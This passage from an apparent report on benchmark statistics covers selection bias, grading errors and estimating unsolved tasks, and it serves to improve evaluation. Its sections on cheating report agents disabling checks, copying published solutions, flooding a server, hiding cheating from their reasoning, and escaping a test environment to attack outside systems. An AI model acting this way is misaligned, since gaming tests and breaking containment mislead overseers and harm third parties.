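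Zhang and colleagues searched for prompts for 11 open models on real mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. The best candidate's measured score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value for SIREN, depending on the subject and the search program. Much of this difference comes from what SIREN measures rather than from inflation in the best candidate's score. With the weights used in these experiments, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 11 percent more weight, so the estimate is close to a plain average of the shortlist, whereas most developers would deploy the top candidate.

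Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared each estimate with the performance of its own deployment rule on fresh data. The average error was 0.22 points for the ordinary best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Each estimate correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in 165 of 176 cases. With more than 1,100 questions and at most ten candidates, the winner's curse was small.

Replacing the gentle weights with a strict choice of the top candidate can make the confidence intervals less reliable. When two candidates were close in quality, the strict rule's 95 percent intervals contained the true value as little as 89.8 percent of the time, because the winner changed from one split to the next and the bootstrap did not capture that variation. SIREN's guarantees also apply only to a frozen shortlist, so they do not hold if an engineer improves the prompt after seeing the result.

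### RULER: correcting a leaderboard

Splitting the tasks requires planning ahead, but a reader of a finished leaderboard has only its results. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the inflation from those results with a method called RULER, which needs only a table of how each entry did on each task.

For a leaderboard with 500 tasks, they draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries again. They measure how far the new winner's score on this sample exceeds its score on the full 500, average this excess over 5,000 samples, and multiply it by √(268/500) because luck matters less on the larger test. They use samples smaller than the full test because a lucky winner's lead would carry over into full-size samples and make its position look too secure. In smaller samples the lead is smaller relative to the noise, so entries of nearly equal quality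 change places more often.

On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, two entries tied for first at 79.2 percent. RULER lowers both to 78.3 percent, an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. If all 173 entries had been equally good with independent errors, the formula would give nearly 5 points. The estimate is much lower because the entries differ in quality and tend to succeed on the same tasks.

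The ranking of the top entries is less certain than their scores. The top two entries came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the samples, and the third came first in 26.4 percent. RULER puts 13 entries in the leading group.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest corrections were on tests with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing the winner on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's average error was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, the correction reduced average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21.

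Individual corrected scores can still be far from the true value. In the same simulations, the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points. RULER can also correct too much when the winner is much better. With two models 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the true inflation was below 0.01 points, but RULER subtracted 0.18. It also doesn't correct for bias from other sources, such as tuning on the public tasks or reporting only the best of several submissions.

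### Simple remedies and their cost

Which remedy works depends on whether the luck came from how the attempts happened to turn out (run luck) or from which tasks happened to be on the test (task luck).

| Remedy | Removes run luck | Removes task luck | Removes the effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the winner again on the same tasks | Yes | No | No |
| Choose on some tasks, score on held-out tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if tuning never used the held-out tasks |
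| Nested selection | Yes | Yes | Only if the tuning starts afresh for each group of tasks |

Testing ten methods once on 100 tasks takes 1,000 runs, and running the winner again adds only 100. The evaluator should report the new result alone, because averaging it with the old one would keep half the inflation from run luck. If all ten methods have the same chance on each task, only run luck can separate their scores, and the new score is free of the winner's curse. If the methods have different strengths, the winner may have won because the test happened to include more tasks that suit it, and a second run on the same tasks will keep that advantage.

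Scoring the chosen method on held-out tasks removes this inflation but makes the measurement less precise. If the evaluator chooses a method using 50 of the 100 tasks and scores it on the other 50, the standard error of its score rises from 5 points to 7.1, and the 95 percent margin of error rises from about 10 points to 14. The choice is also less reliable, because it is based on half as many tasks.

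With few tasks, scoring the winner on held-out tasks can make the estimate less accurate overall. For the ten equal methods with a correlation of 0.6, the winner's naive score is 4.9 points too high on average, and its typical error, counting both bias and noise, is about 6.5 points. The held-out score has no bias, but its typical error is 7.1 points.

Nested selection makes better use of a small test. The evaluator divides the tasks into, say, five groups, chooses the best method on four of them and scores it on the fifth. The evaluator repeats this until each group has been left out once, so every task is scored once, with a method chosen without using that task. In the example, the typical error falls to about 5 points.

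The result applies to the selection procedure rather than to any particular method, since different groups may lead to different choices. It may also be slightly too low if the methods differ in quality, because each choice uses 80 tasks and the final one can use all 100. To account for tuning as well, the developer has to repeat the whole search five times. A program can start each search from scratch, but an engineer who has already read the failures on all 100 tasks will be influenced by them.

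Adding tasks also reduces the inflation, but Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks. When tasks take experts weeks to write, comparing fewer methods may be easier, but that risks leaving out a method that really is better.

### Is an upward bias harmless in safety work?

One might argue that evaluators of dangerous capabilities need not worry about this inflation, because if a score is too high, the developer will take more care than necessary, which is better than taking too little.

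The argument works for a single decision about whether a model is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 percent and the best of ten methods scores 52 percent. Selection can only have raised that score on average, so correcting for it would strengthen the case that these ten methods fall short of the threshold.

The inflation is a poor safety margin for better methods that nobody tried, because its size doesn't depend on how good those methods are. Going from 100 tasks to 1,000 would cut the inflation in the first example from 7.7 points to 2.4 without changing the untried methods. The inflation is also smaller for a rare capability. If the true score is 2 percent, the best of ten methods on 100 tasks looks only about 2 points too high. A developer who wants a margin for untried methods can add one explicitly and explain its size.

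The argument fails when the decision depends on comparing two models. Suppose a developer says that a new model adds little risk because it is no more capable than one already on the market. Outside researchers have tried 50 methods on the older model, but the developer has had time to try only 3 on the new one. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, choosing the best of 50 methods inflated the score by 4.0 points, while choosing the best of 3 inflated it by 1.5. If the two models were equally capable, the new one would look 2.5 points weaker, and the developer would underestimate the risk of releasing it.

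Choosing the best method can also distort trends. A constant inflation would cancel out when comparing one year with the next, but the number of methods tends to grow, and inflation grows with it. Going from 5 equally good methods to 50 on the same 100 tasks raises the expected top score by 5.4 points, even if the model has not changed. On SWE-bench Verified, the highest score rose 13 times in 2025. Seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, which is Xu and colleagues' estimate of how much the current leaders' scores are inflated. Some of these small rises may still reflect real progress, but the scores alone are weak evidence of it.

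The bias can also make a useless safeguard look effective. Suppose a red team tries ten equally good attacks on 100 harmful requests, each with a true success rate of 50 percent. If errors are independent, the best attack will appear to succeed 57.7 percent of the time on average. The developer then adds a safeguard that does nothing and repeats only that attack, which now succeeds about 50 percent of the time. The 7.7-point drop occurs because the attack was chosen for a score that was high by chance. The red team could largely avoid this error by retesting all ten attacks with the safeguard and taking the new maximum, or by rerunning the winning attack before adding the safeguard and using that second score as the baseline.

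When a developer chooses the safeguard with the best test result, the bias is dangerous because it makes that safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose ten safeguards each let 10 percent of attacks through, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 100 attacks. On average, the one with the best result will appear to let through less than 6 percent. If the developer's limit is 7 percent, the chosen safeguard will usually seem to meet it, even though none of the ten does.

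## How do grading errors, guesses and cheating enlarge the combined score?

Scoring a method on new tasks removes the winner's curse but not false successes, which are tasks that a benchmark marks as solved although the model did not do what was required. A wrong answer harms a user whose selector accepts it, but it raises the score when a benchmark's grader accepts it. The oracle union then counts that task as solved even if every later attempt fails.

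Suppose a grader wrongly accepts 2 percent of failed attempts, independently each time. A task the model cannot solve then counts as solved after k attempts with probability 1 − 0.98ᵏ. Similarly, a model that guesses at random among four options is right at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − 0.75ᵏ.

| Attempts | Grader accepts 2% of failures | Guess among four options | Guess among a million numbers |
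|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 25% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 58% | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 94% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 86.7% | almost 100% | 0.01% |

Take a benchmark of 100 tasks, of which the model always solves 60 and can never solve the other 40. If the grader wrongly passes 2 percent of failed attempts, a single run scores 60.8 on average, close to the true score of 60. The union of ten runs scores 67.3, and the union of a hundred scores 94.7. Comparing the union with ten runs of the best method does not reveal this inflation, because those ten runs contain just as many false successes.

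The growth is slower if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. If 2 percent of the unsolvable tasks have a loophole that every run finds, later runs add no false successes to those from the first. For a given average error rate, independent runs inflate the combined score most when every task has the same rate. Real loopholes tend to cluster. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found several tasks in one security benchmark that multiple models had passed in unintended ways. But a new method can add false successes if it opens a new route, such as access to the web.

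### Guessing and the form of the answer

On a four-option test, a union of ten runs is nearly useless, since a model guessing at random would answer 94 percent of the questions correctly at least once. Partial knowledge makes this worse, because a model that can rule out two wrong options needs only three guesses per question to reach 88 percent.

Guessing adds very little to the combined score when answers are hard to anticipate. In FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the answer is often a whole number or a symbolic expression. If the answer is a random whole number between one and a million, a hundred random guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. The secret strings in capture-the-flag exercises are also hard to guess. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess them from clues in the task description but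 never succeeded.

How easily a model can guess an answer depends more on how many answers look possible than on the question's format. A problem whose answer is probably 0, 1 or 2 is almost as easy to guess as a multiple-choice question. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent had to give the label of the blue line in a plot. Nadgir and colleagues found that an agent could guess the label from the order in which a common plotting program assigns colours.

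### Weak tests, leaked answers and open loopholes

A false success can occur without cheating. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes wrong programs that read as honest attempts and pass because the tests are incomplete. Formal proof checkers leave much less room for this, but they check only the statement they are given. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents 68 open problems. AI translated 18 of the statements into the proof language Lean, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain.

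Some agents write code that fits the tests rather than the task. CAISI found that o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks on SWE-bench Verified this way. In one case the bug made a check in the program fail, and the model disabled the check.

Other agents find the answer instead of working it out. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, and people have published solutions to many of them. In CAISI's logs, GPT-5 solved three challenges and o3 solved one by looking up a solution online. CAISI had also left the secret string for one challenge in a configuration file that agents could read.

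Agents can also satisfy the grader without using the intended skill. In CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a known software vulnerability, and the grader checks for an effect on the target server, such as a crash. GPT-4o flooded one server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader recorded a success.

Nadgir and colleagues examined the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, the original version of the benchmark, and found errors in 15 and shortcuts in 20. Four tasks had both, so 31 had at least one fault. A shortcut let the agent get the answer from a file already in the task folder, without running the paper's code. In one task, the agent only had to count the rows of a table that had "TRUE" in a certain column. The team removed 16 tasks, repaired 15 and added 10 new ones to make the 39-task version.

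These faults had gone unnoticed while agents were weak, because they usually got stuck installing old software and never reached the point where a shortcut or a grading error would matter. A benchmark that looked sound with last year's models may therefore produce false successes with this year's, and a more capable scaffold could expose faults in the same way.

### How often do agents cheat?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

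Using these rates as the grader's error rate in the formula above would be a mistake, because they measure how an agent behaves in Gray Swan's scenarios. The number of false successes on another benchmark also depends on whether its tasks have loopholes and whether its grader accepts the result. Some of the behaviour would not produce a false success. For example, Faisal describes an agent that was asked to free up disk space and deleted a file another team was using. The estimates are also imprecise, with an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

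Even on a single benchmark, the cheating rate varies widely with the set-up. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, cite two earlier audits of Cybench, which found cheating in about 0.3 percent of logs and 3.4 percent of successful runs. In their own test of 22 models on 23 challenges, 37 percent of passes involved cheating. They used a broader definition of cheating, gave the agents web search tools and, in the first condition, did not instruct them against looking up solutions. They repeated the test with a standard instruction to solve the challenges legitimately, and with a severe one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

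| | No instruction | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes, all models | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes without cheating | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, passes | 19 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, passes without cheating | 8 | 20 | 14 |

(The standard column leaves out one model whose run failed.)

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap between all passes and clean passes to cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 first passed 19 challenges, 8 of them cleanly, and they describe that score as inflated 2.4 times. But with the standard instruction, the same model solved 20 challenges cleanly, so it had evidently cheated on many challenges that it could solve honestly. The clean count of 8 was therefore a much worse estimate of its ability than the raw count of 19, although some of the difference between conditions may be luck,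 since each was run only once.

### Wrong answer keys and impossible tasks

Grading errors can also lower the union. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer fails whichever method produces it. Of the 15 CORE-Bench tasks with errors, one had a wrong key, three had faulty questions, seven had graders that rejected some valid answers, and four were impossible, for example because a dataset was no longer online. The four impossible tasks alone would cap a union of legitimate solutions at 41 of 45, or 91 percent.

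FrontierMath had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 42 percent of the original problems had errors. After an audit, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems, 123 in the three lower tiers and 12 in Tier 4, the hardest, and removed another 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87 percent on the lower tiers and 88 percent on Tier 4, which would hardly have been possible with the old answer keys. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate that less than 70 percent of the benchmark was within reach predates these corrections.

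A grader that occasionally rejects correct answers at random barely lowers the union score. If it rejects 10 percent of them, a task that the model always solves will fail three times in a row only once in a thousand. Random acceptances of wrong answers, however, accumulate as runs are added, and errors in the answer key remain no matter how many runs there are.

These errors can offset each other. Suppose 10 of the 60 tasks that the model always solves in the earlier example have a wrong answer key, and the grader passes 2 percent of all attempts that should fail under the key it uses. The union of ten runs would score 59, close to the true 60, but nine of those tasks would be counted by mistake. With a hundred runs, the score would rise to 93.

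### Which successes to check

The tasks that only one run solved are the best place to start. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026) gives a formula for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model is right with probability α and the grader accepts a wrong answer with probability ε, the share is

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε]

If the grader accepts 2 percent of wrong answers (ε = 2 percent), 2 percent of accepted answers are wrong on a task the model solves half the time, but 28 percent are wrong on a task it solves one time in twenty. In the paper, human experts also checked accepted answers to mathematics problems. The share that were wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to get an accepted answer, and AI judges underestimated this share.

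*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* found the same pattern in short programming problems. It occurs even though the hundredth attempt is no worse than the first, because the easy tasks already have a success by then and the new successes come from hard tasks.

Checking single successes also takes little work. In the 100-task example, ten runs produce 1,000 transcripts (records of everything the agent wrote and did). On average, about 7.3 tasks are falsely solved, 6.7 of them exactly once. An evaluator can therefore find more than 90 percent of the falsely solved tasks by reading about seven transcripts. On a real benchmark, the evaluator will also have to read some genuine single successes, but the total will still be far below 1,000 transcripts.

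This shortcut misses loopholes that agents find repeatedly. If the answer is in a file that agents open under every method, the task will look reliably solved. The evaluator should also read at least one successful transcript for each remaining task, or search all the transcripts automatically and have a person check what it finds. Kouremetis and colleagues used a model as the first judge, but it missed signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a search for suspicious commands and a human review.

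Asking a model whether it cheated is not enough to detect cheating. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested attempted to cheat. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI manually reviews transcripts before publishing any capability result and treats the counts from its automatic monitor as lower bounds.

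Running a doubtful task again only partly separates real ability from grading error. If the evaluator makes ten more attempts at a task with a single success, a model that truly solves it 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of another success. If the first success was a random grading error that occurs in 2 percent of attempts, the chance is still 18 percent. Requiring two successes before counting a task would remove most random errors, but also many of the rare abilities that the union is meant to include. It would barely help on multiple-choice questions with four options, since ten random guesses include at least two right answers 76 percent of the time.

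The repeated runs must also be independent of each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which 33 percent of agents cheated when their team's shared record was empty, and 94 percent did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Ten successes from a team that shares notes may therefore all come from the same cheat.

Extra runs are more useful after evaluators close the loophole by cutting off web access, removing the leaked file or adding tests, because the runs then show whether the model still succeeds. Evaluators can also leave a loophole open on purpose to measure how often agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in command-line tasks, so the system can identify cheating without a human or AI judge. This method detects only the use of planted loopholes, and the task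 may have others.

Some cases will remain unclear after checking. The evaluator can report the union twice, once with every recorded success and once with only the successes that passed the check, and list the tasks counted only in the first. If both figures fall on the same side of a safety threshold, the doubtful tasks don't affect the decision.

### Does a successful cheat show a capability?

The independent evaluator METR (2026) could not settle on one score for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how it treated cheating. METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Vaughan (2026), in *When Benchmarks Become Adversarial*, lists the results:

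| Treatment of cheated runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range of the test |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheated run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which was often false for Claude Opus 4.8 on Cybench. Discarding the run avoids that assumption but probably biases the score upward if models cheat more on tasks they cannot solve. Counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it did not show.

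A cheat should count if the same shortcut would exist in the situation that the test represents. An attacker facing a new system has no published walkthrough for it, so a flag copied from the web is weak evidence of the attacker's chances. But when GPT-4o flooded the server in CVE-Bench, it took the server offline without showing that it could exploit the vulnerability, and someone worried about outages should count that.

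Cheating can also reveal a more worrying ability than the one being tested. AISI once gave a model a security task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own evaluation system, and set off a security alert. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark escaped their offline test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If evaluators record such runs only as failures, they leave out the strongest evidence the runs contain about what the models can do, so they should report them separately.

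## Can the model do more than all tested methods together?

Even after evaluators remove false successes, the oracle union is not an upper bound on what the model can do, because it covers only the methods they tried and the runs they made of each. More runs of the same methods may solve additional tasks, and evaluators can estimate roughly how many. Untried methods may also solve other tasks, but the recorded runs contain very little information about those.

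### FrontierMath in October 2025

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) is an attempt to estimate how much models could solve beyond what they had solved in the recorded runs. At the time, the best single run Epoch AI had seen solved 29 percent of the 290 private problems in the three lower tiers. Earlier work had suggested that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k. If that growth continued, enough runs would solve every problem on any benchmark.

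Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

| Runs (k) | GPT-5, pass@k | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent, pass@k | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

The gains shrank by about one percentage point with each doubling of the number of runs. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would gain another half a point at 64 runs and nothing after that, so Epoch AI concluded that its score would level off below 50 percent. As a check, Epoch AI drew ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them.

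Epoch AI then pooled all 127 of its existing runs, from many models, and found that 165 problems (57 percent) had at least one success. It had sorted the runs into six groups, such as the GPT-5 runs and the ChatGPT Agent runs, and 140 of the 165 problems had a success in at least two groups. Of the other 25, ChatGPT Agent solved 14, while the 32 runs of GPT-5 solved one. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which no other system in the pool had, because some of the problems require adapting obscure published results. That is plausible, but ChatGPT Agent also differed from the others in its model and scaffold.

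Epoch AI reached the cap of 70 percent by starting from 57 percent and adding 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, with nearly all of those points for ChatGPT Agent. It added another 6 for all the other models, guessing that they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent. The estimate is for the models of October 2025 with the tools they had then, and Epoch AI expected later models to do better.

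### How well do the assumptions hold?

The cap depends most on how the gains shrink. If each doubling adds a point less than the last, the gains soon reach zero. But the ChatGPT Agent figures fit a constant ratio about as well, with each gain about 83 percent of the one before. Gains that shrink this way never reach zero, and together they would add another 20 points for ChatGPT Agent instead of 6. For GPT-5, the ratio is about 73 percent, which would add 4 points. With these numbers, Epoch AI's sum comes to 101 percent, which is impossible but shows how little a few doublings constrain the cap. Epoch AI acknowledges it can't rule out very slow growth without a limit.

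Epoch AI also added the gains as if they didn't overlap, which raises the estimate. Since GPT-5 had solved only one problem that nothing else had, most of the further problems it solved would probably already be in the 57 percent.

The check on ten problems was too small to rule out much. If 30 of the 125 unsolved problems had been solvable within 100 more attempts, a random draw of ten would still have missed all of them about 6 percent of the time. Those 30 problems would be a tenth of the benchmark. Rarer successes are easier to miss. Epoch AI imagines a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would solve it once in 1,024 attempts on average and need 709 attempts for an even chance of success. If all ten problems had been like this, 100 attempts at each would have produced no success 38 percent of the time.

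A wrong answer key flattens the curve just as a problem that is too hard does. Epoch AI allowed for errors in 10 percent of the problems but later found them in 42 percent. The models may therefore have been able to solve some of the 125 unsolved problems, and the October 2025 models might have passed 70 percent on the corrected version.

Later results don't settle the matter. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent in one run on the uncorrected problems, less than the pooled models had solved between them. Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected problems, but that doesn't test the old cap because both the model and the problems had changed.

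Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, is better evidence of whether a union predicts what the next model will solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight together. Before that comparison, all models combined had solved eight of the 48 problems. By the release of GPT-5.4, the total had grown to 18. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems in one run, but only one of them was new. For that problem, it appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work. Ten runs of the standard GPT-5.4 added one more, for a total of 20.

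Earlier models had already solved 17 of the 18 problems at least once. The union of solved problems was a good guide to what the next model would solve in a single run, but it had more than doubled within a few model releases.

### How far can a few runs be extrapolated?

Epoch AI's difficulty in finding the cap is general. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n runs per task usually do not determine pass@k for any k larger than n, however many tasks the benchmark has. If p is the model's chance of solving a task in one run, we can estimate the averages over tasks of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ from n runs per task. But pass@k depends on the averages of all powers up to pᵏ. Adding tasks makes these estimates more precise but does not determine the higher averages.

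For example, if the model solves a task once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 97 percent chance of failing all 16 of 16 runs, which would make the task look impossible. Over 1,000 runs, it has an 86 percent chance of solving the task at least once.

Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 runs per problem to calculate how wide the uncertainty is. For each set of problems, they worked out every failure rate at 1,000 attempts that was consistent with the counts from 16 or 64 runs.

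| Problems unsolved after 1,000 attempts | From 10,000 runs | Possible range, 16 runs | Possible range, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09–16.8% | 6.6–6.8% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003–7.6% | 3.1–3.2% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21–0.48% | 0.21% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71% | 50–78% | 71% |

These ranges leave out the sampling error from using a limited number of tasks, so a real evaluation would be less certain. Still, increasing the runs from 16 to 64 made the ranges far narrower.

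Their simplest bound is almost useless for GPT-5. It uses only the share of tasks that no run solved, which was 54 percent after 32 runs. Given only that figure, the share still unsolved after 1,000 runs could be anywhere from practically zero to 54 percent. The low end would require every task to have the same 2 percent chance of success per run, which GPT-5's single-run score of 29 percent rules out. Using the full counts of how many runs solved each task would therefore give a narrower range.

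A fitted curve gives a single answer, but it assumes a shape for the part that the runs cannot show. With 64 runs per task, the Beta distribution that researchers often use for pass@k put the smaller model's unsolved share on MATH at 8.7 percent, while the best estimate from the full data was 6.6 percent. On GSM8K, its estimate was far too low, at about 0.001 percent compared with a best estimate of 0.21 percent. One of the 127 GSM8K problems had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, while all the others were above 20 percent, and a smooth curve fitted to the easy problems gives almost no probability to such an outlier.

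Fitting a power law directly to the pass@k scores has other weaknesses. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, the usual regression treats the scores for different k as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same runs. If extra attempts quickly solve most of the remaining tasks but only slowly solve a small hard group, a short series of scores also mainly reflects the quick gains and can miss the slower trend that matters for the ceiling.

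The same paper recommends spending extra attempts on the tasks that look hardest, because knowing whether a task's success rate is 25 or 75 percent doesn't help forecast pass@1,000. For one simple estimator, it is best to give the most attempts to tasks with a success rate of about 1 in 2k. Singh and Singh caution that this doesn't remove the need to assume a shape. Both papers also assume that every attempt starts afresh, which excludes agents that learn from previous failures.

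Short extrapolations are much safer. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a Beta model fitted to two runs predicted the share of coding problems that a model would solve in all five runs. The average error across 16 models was 2.3 points, or 1.5 when the Beta model was fitted to three runs. It is therefore reasonable to use a Beta model to extrapolate from 5 runs to 10, but extrapolating from 5 to 1,000 is mostly guesswork.

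### Counting unsolved tasks like unseen species

Ecologists use formulas to estimate how many species live in a forest from those caught in their traps. If we treat each run as a trap and each solved task as a species it caught, the same formulas estimate how many tasks the model could solve but hasn't yet.

The oldest of these formulas goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who needed to estimate the frequencies of rare code elements in wartime messages. If Q₁ tasks were each solved by only one of m runs, the expected number of new tasks solved in the next run is about Q₁/m. This is because each run solved, on average, Q₁/m tasks that no other run did, and the next run should do about the same.

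The Chao2 estimator goes further and estimates how many solvable tasks remain in total. If the m runs solved S tasks, Q₁ of them in exactly one run and Q₂ in exactly two, the estimate is

S + ((m − 1)/m) × Q₁² / (2 × Q₂)

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) derives this from the Good-Turing approach. The tasks solved exactly once have an average success rate of about 2Q₂ / ((m − 1)Q₁). The tasks not yet solved are presumably no easier, so their average rate is no higher. Since the next run should solve Q₁/m new tasks, the number of unsolved tasks must be at least Q₁/m divided by that rate, which is the second term of the formula.

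Suppose ten runs of one method together solve 60 of 100 tasks, including eight that only one run solved and five that exactly two runs solved. The next run should solve 0.8 new tasks on average. Chao2 gives 60 + 0.9 × 64/10, or 65.8, so the method could solve about six more tasks. Finding them all would take roughly 35 more runs, according to another of Chao and Colwell's formulas.

The result is a lower bound, which is a problem for safety decisions because the model may be able to solve more tasks than the estimate suggests. If the unsolved tasks are on average half as likely to be solved as those solved once, twice as many of them are needed to produce the same expected 0.8 successes. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) compared many such estimators on real and simulated data. Simple estimators based on items seen once tended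 to underestimate when the sample was small and the items varied widely in frequency. Language model benchmarks probably fit that description, since they mix easy and nearly impossible tasks.

Good-Turing gives very different results for the two systems on the FrontierMath runs. GPT-5 solved four more problems between 16 and 32 runs, or a quarter of a problem per run. Newly solved problems become rarer as runs accumulate, so the next run should add no more than that on average. ChatGPT Agent gained 12 problems between 8 and 16 runs, or 1.5 per run, and was probably much further from its limit.

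Grading errors can badly distort the estimate, because false successes tend to occur only once. Biologists have the same problem when they count genetic sequences, where Schmitz and Rahmann note that those seen only once are often reading errors, which researchers remove before the analysis. If four of the eight single successes in the example were false, the estimate would fall from 65.8 to 57.4. Chao2 can also exceed the number of tasks on the benchmark, and then it gives no useful limit.

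In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate version of Good-Turing to estimate how many mathematical theorems a language model could name. They asked each model for 20 theorems at a time, repeated the request 30,000 times, and checked the names against reference sites. ChatGPT-4o named 702 distinct theorems and the older ChatGPT-3.5 named 868. However, the estimated total was higher for ChatGPT-4o, at 1,189 compared with 1,064 for ChatGPT-3.5.

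The repeated requests fit the statistical model well because they are random draws from the same process. But Li and colleagues extrapolated to 100 times as many further requests as they had made. In Schmitz and Rahmann's tests, the best extrapolation methods were accurate for samples up to ten times larger than the original, so the estimated totals are much less certain than the counts.

### Why the species formulas fail for hand-picked methods

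Putting methods in place of runs, so that S becomes the oracle union of five methods and Q₁ the number of tasks that only one of them solved, violates the assumptions of Chao and Colwell's model. The model requires random and independent sampling units, with a given species equally likely to turn up in each. Runs of one method with fixed settings meet this requirement, but a handful of methods that an engineer chose does not.

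If five prompts without web access all solve the same 50 tasks, no task has only one success, so the Chao2 estimate of further solvable tasks is zero. An agent with web search could still solve 14 more, as ChatGPT Agent did on FrontierMath. The estimate is correct for prompts like those five but doesn't cover methods that use web search. If an engineer deliberately picks methods that are as different as possible, many tasks will have only one success, and the estimate may be too high.

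Five methods also give very little data. With four tasks each solved by exactly one method and two tasks each solved by exactly two methods, Chao2 adds 3.2 tasks. If a third method had also solved one of those two tasks, Chao2 would add 6.4.

The formula makes sense if the evaluator defines a large pool of methods, such as all the prompts that a program can generate, and draws from it at random. The result applies only to that pool, and the pool can't include methods that researchers have not yet invented.

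### When success is too rare to observe

In the ten-step problem, a thousand full attempts would produce about one success on average. That is too few for a useful estimate, so evaluators look for other ways to measure small success rates.

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* examines two proposed solutions. The milestone method divides the task into subtasks and combines their success rates. For the ten-step problem, an evaluator could start the model at the beginning of each step 100 times, with all earlier steps done correctly, and multiply the ten success rates. This would take 1,000 short runs and give a typical error of about a third of the true value.

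The milestone method is more precise, but the analysis found that it underestimated the true solve rate on many real-world tasks because its assumptions are too restrictive. This can happen when an agent can succeed by a route that skips a milestone, because the product of the step rates leaves out those successes.

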